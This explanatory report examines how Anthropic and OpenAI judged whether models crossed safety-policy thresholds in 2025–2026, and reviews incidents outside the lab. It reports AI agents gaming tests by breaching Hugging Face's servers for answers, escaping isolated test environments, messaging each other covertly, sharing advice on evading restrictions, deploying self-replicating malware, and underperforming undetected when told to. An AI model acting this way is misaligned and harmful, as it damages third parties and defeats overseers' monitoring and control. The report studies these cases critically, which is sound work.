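Lack of realism is the hardest fault to correct. None of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed earned a high rating for how well its results would apply outside the experiment. The reviewers suggest that a high rating may be impossible for the most dangerous abilities, because no responsible researcher would create the real conditions. For example, Palisade could let a model spread across four rented machines under Palisade's control, but it could not release one on the open internet to see whether hosting companies and security teams would remove the copies quickly enough.

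## Developers' decisions on whether a threshold was crossed

Testers could rarely establish whether a model had the abilities named in a safety policy, but developers still had to decide whether to release it. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each declared that a model had reached a high threshold, or that they could no longer show it was below one. Test scores contributed to these decisions, but staff had to judge what the scores meant.

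### Biological weapons, May 2025

Anthropic first used its Level 3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It had ruled this out for earlier models, but could not do so for Opus 4 because the model had improved so much in the relevant areas. Under the policy then in force, that doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards.

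Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists what Level 3 involves. Classifiers check conversations for weapons-related content in real time, and staff vet any user who needs an exemption. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards and has added controls against theft of the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released on the same day as Opus 4, stayed at Level 2, where the main protections are training the model to refuse harmful requests and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

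Few customers need help with dangerous pathogens, so unnecessary safeguards would have hurt Anthropic much less than an unnecessary pause in training. The safeguards may have been unnecessary, since the randomised trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from using models of about that period, although it could have missed a moderate one. Applying them while the question was open still seems right, given how much harm could have followed if they had been needed and Anthropic had not applied them.

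Anthropic carried out the duty less well than it had applied the trigger. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised its earlier assessment of the risk. Anthropic had also narrowed its Level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first had to meet that standard. The company gave a plausible reason for the change, but it was deciding how demanding the duty would be just before accepting it.

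### The February 2026 report on automated research

The evidence about AI research was harder to interpret. In its February report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could carry out long software engineering tasks to a high standard but was far from able to fully automate research and development. It rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low". It also said it hoped to develop new assessments of research ability because models were starting to saturate the existing ones.

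Much of the evidence for this rating was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists Anthropic's internal research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff about their use of the model. Anthropic published only summaries of the results.

METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are difficult to get.

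METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate progress before full automation. This was a serious omission, because the threshold that took effect that month concerned a model that could compress two years of progress into one. People might achieve that by using AI throughout their work, even if it replaced none of them. Anthropic had therefore argued mainly about a narrower question than whether the model met the threshold in its own policy.

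METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Some of this evidence became available only after the model's release, so it could not have justified Anthropic's decision to release it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's report.

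Staff surveys can err in either direction. In *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, wunan relays a commenter's doubts about a system card (a developer's safety report on a new model) in which heavy users' estimates of their own speed-up had a median of two times and a mean of more than three. The commenter did not believe the figures because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Surveys about speed may therefore exaggerate acceleration, while surveys on whether a model could do researchers' jobs might understate its abilities, because researchers know best which parts of the work it does badly.

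### August 2026: just under a factor of two

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. It covered the company's models as of 15 July, a week after Anthropic revised the research threshold. According to a summary carried by Webull, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. AI was making research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe it had doubled the pace. The company was less confident in this conclusion than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. It rated the risk as low and found that its models did not meet the threshold.

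The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. If research was still less than twice as fast, most of the extra code did not speed it up. Some of it may have gone into work that engineers would previously have skipped as not worth the effort.

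METR, which had access to the private version of the August report, found that Anthropic expressed more doubt in it than in the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

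METR's criticism is fair, because 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below the threshold and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Anthropic's public statement accurately described its central estimate, but a reader could easily have concluded that the company was well below the threshold.

Whether a threshold counted as crossed also depended on the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a model counted as over a threshold unless staff could show it was far enough below. A company that privately thought it had plausibly exceeded a factor of two could hardly have met that standard. The 2026 policy reversed the burden, so the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. The uncertainty was similar for biology in 2025 and AI research in 2026, but only the biology decision led to new safeguards.

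METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and described the threshold as an early warning. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July. METR's review appeared twelve weeks after the report, and until then the public had only Anthropic's version.

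METR also reviewed the August report's section on misaligned AI systems, where Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. An argument based on limited ability weakens with each more capable model, so Anthropic cannot rely on it for long.

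### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR studied the acceleration much more closely between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic during that period. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

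METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
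| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not have surprised METR | From about 1.3 to 3 times |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is not real. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic did, which would make Anthropic's scores the better measure of its progress.

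The estimate is also of little use for judging work without clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the restriction to well-specified tasks, where models had improved most reliably.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

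These figures alone do not show that Anthropic had met its threshold. The policy requires progress to be double both the past pace and the pace Anthropic would now expect without significant help from AI. Suppose the current pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have risen to about 1.18 times the old one, so AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast. With the same 80 percent share, the pace would have to reach almost 2.7 times the old one before AI had doubled it, which is within METR's 95 percent interval but close to the top. This assumes that AI contributed little before October 2025. If it had already been speeding up research, the 1.6 would be higher.

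Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, disagreed with Anthropic and concluded that it appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She summarised the policy as comparing current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and on that comparison, progress about twice as fast is enough to cross the threshold. Her disagreement therefore seems to have come at least partly from how she read the definition. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not seen the private version of its report.

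Outsiders could not tell from the published evidence whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate concern, since details of a faster research method could spread the acceleration that the threshold is supposed to detect. But the redactions meant the public had to rely on METR's judgment of evidence that, according to METR, often had several plausible interpretations.

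In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Mowshowitz also pointed out that someone who looked only at released models could see steady progress with a single jump when Mythos arrived. The case for acceleration was much stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models were included. If so, people outside the company may learn of an acceleration several months late, even if they analyse the public data correctly.

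### The November finding

Anthropic announced its decision in the documents for its stock market listing. In the first version, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it acknowledged that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

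The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the card was about one model and the filing was about where the company expected its research to go.

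A company that relies on expectations recognises faster progress with less delay. The delay is a practical problem, since Anthropic admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration. A company that waited for certainty could build another generation of models before changing its safeguards.

Outsiders cannot check a forecast that Anthropic has not published. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss. Such forecasts have also been unreliable. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's later estimate.

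The risk of lawsuits may also have influenced the decision. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a company's registration documents, so a company about to sell shares has a reason to disclose a risk early. This would partly offset the usual incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Anthropic has not said that this influenced its decision, and METR's report, published five days earlier, may have mattered more. Still, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where someone following its safety commitments would have looked first.

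### What the finding required

Anthropic did not have to stop training or withdraw a model. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic planned to do the following at this threshold:

- complete ambitious research projects aimed at protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models
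- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- make its own staff better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined
- report on progress and findings in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one external party

The logs address the risk that AI will soon do more research than people can follow. Anthropic warned investors that it might lose visibility into processes that would become hard for any group of people to understand. But the policy sets no date for completing the logs, the security projects or the other technical work, so outsiders could not easily tell when Anthropic had fallen behind.

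It is unclear whether the policy required an external review in this case. Anthropic must obtain a full review when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. In November, Anthropic found that the company had met the threshold but that its newest released model had not. A strict reader could argue that no existing model was yet highly capable, although the policy's wording on the threshold allows for expected progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review either way.

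In a full review, the reviewers receive an almost unredacted report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, still decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create the risk anyway.

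### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI reached a clearer verdict on hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, it said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. A model is rated Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

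Because of this doubt, OpenAI immediately restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection for the weights, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. It also paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents compromised another company's systems during a cyber test.

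OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

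Security experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It found new flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when someone opened a web page. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not match the threshold exactly. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI described expert tests of one browser and one operating system. Its staff inferred that a model that could defeat these could probably defeat others. The inference seems sound, since both are among the hardest targets for human attackers, but even the clearest of these decisions required judgment.

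The new safeguards had to address the risks that criminals would use Astra and that Astra would act against instructions. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more firmly, and it refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to obtain forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying, however, and if ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 59 percent. Other protections should lower that figure, including monitors that can stop a suspicious task. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

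OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after first raising the possibility of a Critical rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. It also never tried to attack the surrounding systems in tests where GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 56 percent of the time. OpenAI later cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

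Other results in the card weaken the case for the monitors. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that it had told the model to do these things. Undetected underperformance makes any finding that a model is below a threshold less reliable. It does not undermine the Critical rating, because a model cannot fake a working attack by hiding its ability.

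Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided an external check three months after the release. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), it reported that Astra and its successor compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. AISI had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, never succeeded.

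AISI concluded that the results supported the Critical rating for both models. The tests had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the results do not show how often Astra would defeat a real company's defenses. The two models, which OpenAI had placed on opposite sides of its threshold, performed very differently in the tests.

Anthropic had no equivalent decision to make, because its policy contains no threshold for cyberattacks. A company can therefore comply with its own policy while releasing a model whose hacking ability would require new safeguards under another company's policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the omission odd, although he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough.

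### OpenAI's figures on research

AI self-improvement is also a tracked category in OpenAI's framework. The seven main points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra cover cyberattacks, alignment and monitoring, but include no rating for self-improvement. Two months later, OpenAI published figures relevant to such a rating.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

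OpenAI's High threshold refers to the help of a strong mid-career research engineer, and an engineer who failed at most of their half-day tasks would not count as strong. But an AI agent can work on many tasks at once, and a researcher can discard the failures, so a 46 percent success rate may still save a lot of time. OpenAI had said in September that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which suggests ability somewhat below the High threshold.

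The figure is also much lower than benchmark results suggest. On METR's simple curve, a 46 percent success rate on three-hour tasks corresponds to a time horizon of about two and a half hours, whereas METR had estimated about 12 hours for a leading model as early as March. Some of the difference may arise because OpenAI's staff know their own software and so work faster than METR's contractors. Real research also involves unclear goals and large systems that benchmarks leave out.

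The rate depends on which tasks researchers hand over. The doubling would understate the improvement if researchers trust the agents more than they did in March and give them harder work, and would overstate it if they have learned which tasks to avoid. To compare the figures with the High threshold, OpenAI would also need to estimate how much the agents speed up its research, the same problem Anthropic and METR faced.

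### Judgment in place of fixed tests

There is a good case for letting people judge whether a threshold was crossed. With a fixed pass mark on ExploitBench, Astra's perfect score would have been decisive even if the model had memorised the answers. With a pass mark on Anthropic's task tests, AI research would probably have counted as automated while models still chose poor research directions. A rule that required an observed doubling would have prevented Anthropic from acting on a forecast. METR's conclusions also rested on judgment, including its estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration.

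Staff who work with a model every day can notice weaknesses that no test covers, so their views are useful evidence. But Anthropic's February survey was of poor quality, and METR recommended a larger sample, finer answer options and different framing. If Anthropic also asked the same questions about every model, it could track changes in the answers, which would be less affected by any general tendency of staff to overestimate their productivity.

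The main argument against relying on judgment is that two people can look at the same facts and disagree without either being clearly wrong. Anthropic described its July acceleration as less than a factor of two, METR would have called it roughly two, and by November Cotra thought the company had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz describes the rules in these policies as "serious but not literal", and wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think that meeting it should not count. This would produce more false alarms, but a company that can decide afterwards which crossings count has not really committed itself to anything.

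Treating doubt as a trigger avoids part of this problem, because a company can act without first resolving the disagreement. This works best when the safeguards are fairly cheap, as with the biology classifiers, or when the company can soon learn more, as OpenAI did with Astra in 25 days. Permanent doubt makes the approach work poorly, because developers can rule out fewer abilities as tests saturate, and the trigger would eventually apply to every new model, however dangerous. If a company had to halt development each time, it would be under great pressure to change the rule. Anthropic removed its lower research threshold in the same month that it said it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed it.

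Developers could keep their discretion and still make their judgments easier to check. Before training a model, a company could publish the measurements it would consider and the results that would change its mind, and then explain any departure from them. In July, for instance, Anthropic could have stated which index it would use for the pace of progress and whether 1.97 would count as two. It could still have reached a different conclusion than the index supported, but readers would have known that it had.

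External evaluators can also test a company's reasoning if they see enough of the evidence. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. These terms are considerably better than those of the misalignment review published the same month. METR still has no power over the decision itself, so an evaluator who thinks Anthropic has crossed a threshold can say so publicly but cannot make the duties take effect.

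## Incidents and harms outside the laboratory

One well-documented incident can show that a list of triggers had a gap or that a threshold was too high, but years without a catastrophe show much less. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5 percent a year, there would still be about an 86 percent chance of three years without one. It would take 59 such years to rule out a 5 percent annual chance with 95 percent confidence, and AI would have changed greatly by then. Safeguards may also be the reason no catastrophe occurred.

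Any published count of smaller incidents is a minimum, because it depends on how hard people look. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts, that the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests. In August Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

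### Replication outside tests

Several public cases from 2026 come close to self-replication outside tests, but none shows an AI model copying itself onto other people's machines and continuing to run there.

Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents and found more than 15,000 edits by agents on a German-language wiki for programmers. According to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Reuters report, OpenAI's agents had used the wiki to exchange advice on cheating at their tasks and getting around the company's restrictions. When an administrator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups and left notes about where to find them. Server logs linked much of the activity to the Microsoft cloud that OpenAI uses. OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks without disclosing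 it.

Only text persisted on the wiki. The agents that wrote it ran on computing power OpenAI paid for, so the company could have stopped them by ending their runs, whether or not the pages were removed. The case still matters because one agent's notes can influence the next, so bad behaviour can continue after the agent that started it has stopped.

SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports another case, in which three instances of the same Claude model deployed such malware against one another. Anthropic had given them the job of moving a shared program into a different programming language, but their objectives conflicted. Anthropic designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already observed in real deployments, but the malware appeared in a test. Self-replicating malware can spread without carrying a model's weights,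 as ordinary worms do.

Anthropic has also tested whether small models could spread across cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports that the experiments do not show that a fully autonomous AI worm is loose outside the lab, though Anthropic thinks small models may soon be able to spread this way. If so, the high cost of suitable computers would become less of a limit on escaped copies.

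These cases are weak evidence that replication has not happened elsewhere. The wiki edits were publicly visible for about three months before the two researchers found them, and the owner of a badly secured television box might never notice a small model running on it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents in the most serious known incident did not need to copy themselves, because their developer was already running many of them at once. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on computers isolated from the internet. The models got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on GPT-5.6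 Sol also took part.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained login details and some internal data. OpenAI (2026) also found that its models had used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

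No human told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI had set them 898 tasks, including 198 that its models had never solved. Some of those 198 may have had no solution. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages and began to divide up the work. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent came from the unsolved group. Most agents already had the correct answer but mistakenly believed the grading software would reject it, so much of the intrusion could not have improved their scores. A few agents recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to join in, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

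Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is a short time to study an intrusion that lasted for days, but the investigation means the public does not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

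To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the protections it gives customers. The incident is rare evidence of what can happen when safeguards are absent. In later experiments, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so a threshold based only on ability would not reflect this difference.

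Other developers had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's first three incidents to an outside contractor's test environment that mistakenly allowed internet access. It also describes a separate test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems before release.

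### Which trigger should have caught it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had described this danger fifteen months earlier. Its entry for High cyber capability includes the risk that models able to act alone for long periods could get around isolated test environments and monitoring. The framework requires safeguards against misaligned models when OpenAI uses a High model internally on a large scale. GPT-5.6 Sol was already rated High, so at least one of the models involved had met the trigger.

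The duty attached to that trigger was in dispute before July. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for hacking, without the safeguards against misalignment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI replied that such a model needed them only if it also had long-range autonomy, but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous".

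The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk, but it lists the safeguards without that condition. OpenAI's reading also made a required safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which the framework listed only as a subject for research, with no threshold. The risk was foreseeable, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, called the planned safeguards against misalignment inadequate and raised particular concern about the cyber thresholds, because no other category triggered those safeguards.

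By July the dispute about autonomy hardly mattered, because the agents had worked for days without human direction. OpenAI could still plausibly argue that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", but that reading would leave the most capable models with the weakest protection while testers were encouraging them to hack.

Critics argued that the higher threshold, Critical, also applied, which would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project told Nolan (2026) that a plain reading of the framework supported this view. He acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute, because a model meets the threshold only if it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the intrusion may not have demonstrated the most severe kind.

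The Critical threshold failed to trigger stronger safeguards in time, either because OpenAI did not recognise that the research model met it, or because it was too high to cover a model that could break into another company unaided. OpenAI could reply that Critical is meant for catastrophes and this was not one, but the damage was small partly because the agents were looking for test answers. Agents with the same skills could have done far more harm if they had been pursuing another goal.

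Any trigger that depends on a test also requires the developer to measure a dangerous ability before it knows whether the threshold has been crossed. In this case the measurement caused the harm, so safeguards that begin only once the results are in would come too late. OpenAI's framework did allow for earlier action, because it called for extra protection for models that the company only expected to reach Critical.

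The first warning came in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, when an OpenAI team noticed an agent exchanging messages, as well as some forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an internal system to fail. The leaders who responded did not understand how extensively the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed after repairs. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert. OpenAI says its newer monitors would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the intrusion.

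A simple rule to stop all related tests whenever an agent reached the internet without permission would probably have worked better than any capability threshold. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. For the most severe alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such rules are triggered by something an agent has done, which is usually easier to establish than what a model could do. They would not replace capability thresholds, because a model's first dangerous act might be catastrophic.

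Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also begun to rewrite the framework. The company said the changes were part of a general tightening of its standards and not only a reaction to the breach.

Even after the intrusion had happened, it did not clearly meet the legal triggers. California's SB 53 was in force, and the New York and Illinois laws due in 2027 define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds of incident in this definition require actual injury, death or very large damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt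 that the intrusion met all these conditions.

They also point out that officials may need a report to judge whether the risk has increased, but under the law developers must decide this before officials have the evidence. The same weakness is clearer in the AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of events outside structured testing, although its sponsors cited this intrusion as a reason for the bill.

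### Faster discovery of software flaws

In its July disclosure, OpenAI wrote that AI was accelerating both the discovery and the exploitation of software flaws. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, but if that share stays the same while the total grows, the number they exploit will also grow.

If attackers exploited one in every hundred recorded flaws, a doubling of the yearly total from 50,000 to 100,000 would raise the number they exploited from 500 to 1,000. But defenders know about each recorded flaw and can try to fix it, and some of these flaws would have existed unnoticed for years.

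Faster discovery supports OpenAI's decision to make automated discovery of flaws part of its High threshold, but it does not show whether attackers or defenders have gained more, which is the question behind that threshold. To answer that question, researchers would need to know how much damage the attacks caused and how quickly organisations installed the fixes.

### Capabilities that left the lists

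Persuasion was one of the categories in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. Its Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that society would have to respond to some of them, but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

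In experiments, conversations with chatbots have shifted people's political opinions. These shifts fall far short of OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion, which supports its view that persuasion should not be listed with biological weapons. But the experiments also show that researchers can measure persuasion, and even a small shift could matter in a close vote if most voters used the same chatbot. OpenAI could have kept persuasion on its research list, as it did with replication.

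European rules have partly brought the category back. To comply with them, OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a risk in its governance framework, but defines no levels for it and calls its approach exploratory. The company thinks monitoring after release is more useful than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend heavily on who uses the model and how many people they reach.

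Anthropic's omission of hacking is harder to defend. Its earlier policy never set a formal cyber threshold but listed cyber operations as a capability under active assessment. Version 3.0 (February 2026) removed that reference. GovAI found no explanation for the removal in the policy and suggested that Anthropic may now consider cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Less than six months later, OpenAI could not rule out its first Critical rating, for hacking. By then Anthropic also knew of three intrusions by its own models. The one it discovered in August had happened the month before Anthropic removed the reference.

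### Harms below the level of catastrophe

Fraud and harm to vulnerable users would rarely meet any of these triggers, however common they became. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A fraud that cost each victim $10,000 would need 20 million victims to reach $200 billion. California's threshold is lower, at $1 billion, but the damage must come from a single incident, so a thousand unconnected frauds of $1 million each would not count. The companies reply that these policies are meant only for catastrophes and that other rules deal with everyday harm. OpenAI states in the framework that its wider safety work covers many less severe risks. This reply is fair, since consumer law and ordinary product safety suit such harms better. The policies' narrow scope also means that a developer can comply fully with its frontier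 safety policy while its products regularly hurt people.

### Scoring the triggers

Besides misses and false alarms, the table lists triggers as hits or undecided. A trigger is a hit if a model met it before the danger that the trigger stood for appeared outside tests. It is undecided if nobody could apply it or if safeguards may have changed the outcome.

| Trigger | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
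| Robots that reproduce and improve themselves (British paper, 2006) | False alarm | A robot could assemble copies of itself by 2005, which gave nobody a reason to grant it rights; this applies only to the replication half |
| The most sophisticated autonomous robots (European Parliament, 2017) | Undecided | The resolution had no measure of sophistication |
| AI designed to self-improve recursively or self-replicate (Asilomar, 2017) | Undecided | The principle had no test or threshold |
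| Early signs of replication (Anthropic, 2023) | Undecided | Models can replicate onto easy targets in tests, but the known outside cases fall short of replication |
| Copying without human approval (Beijing red line, 2024) | False alarm | The Fudan agents arguably crossed the literal line in a task that required no ability to escape |
| Help with biological weapons (Anthropic, applied in 2025) | Undecided | The trial with novices could have missed a moderate benefit, and safeguards may have prevented misuse |
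| High cyber capability (OpenAI, 2025) | Hit | GPT-5.6 Sol had this rating before the intrusion, although the safeguards did not cover the test |
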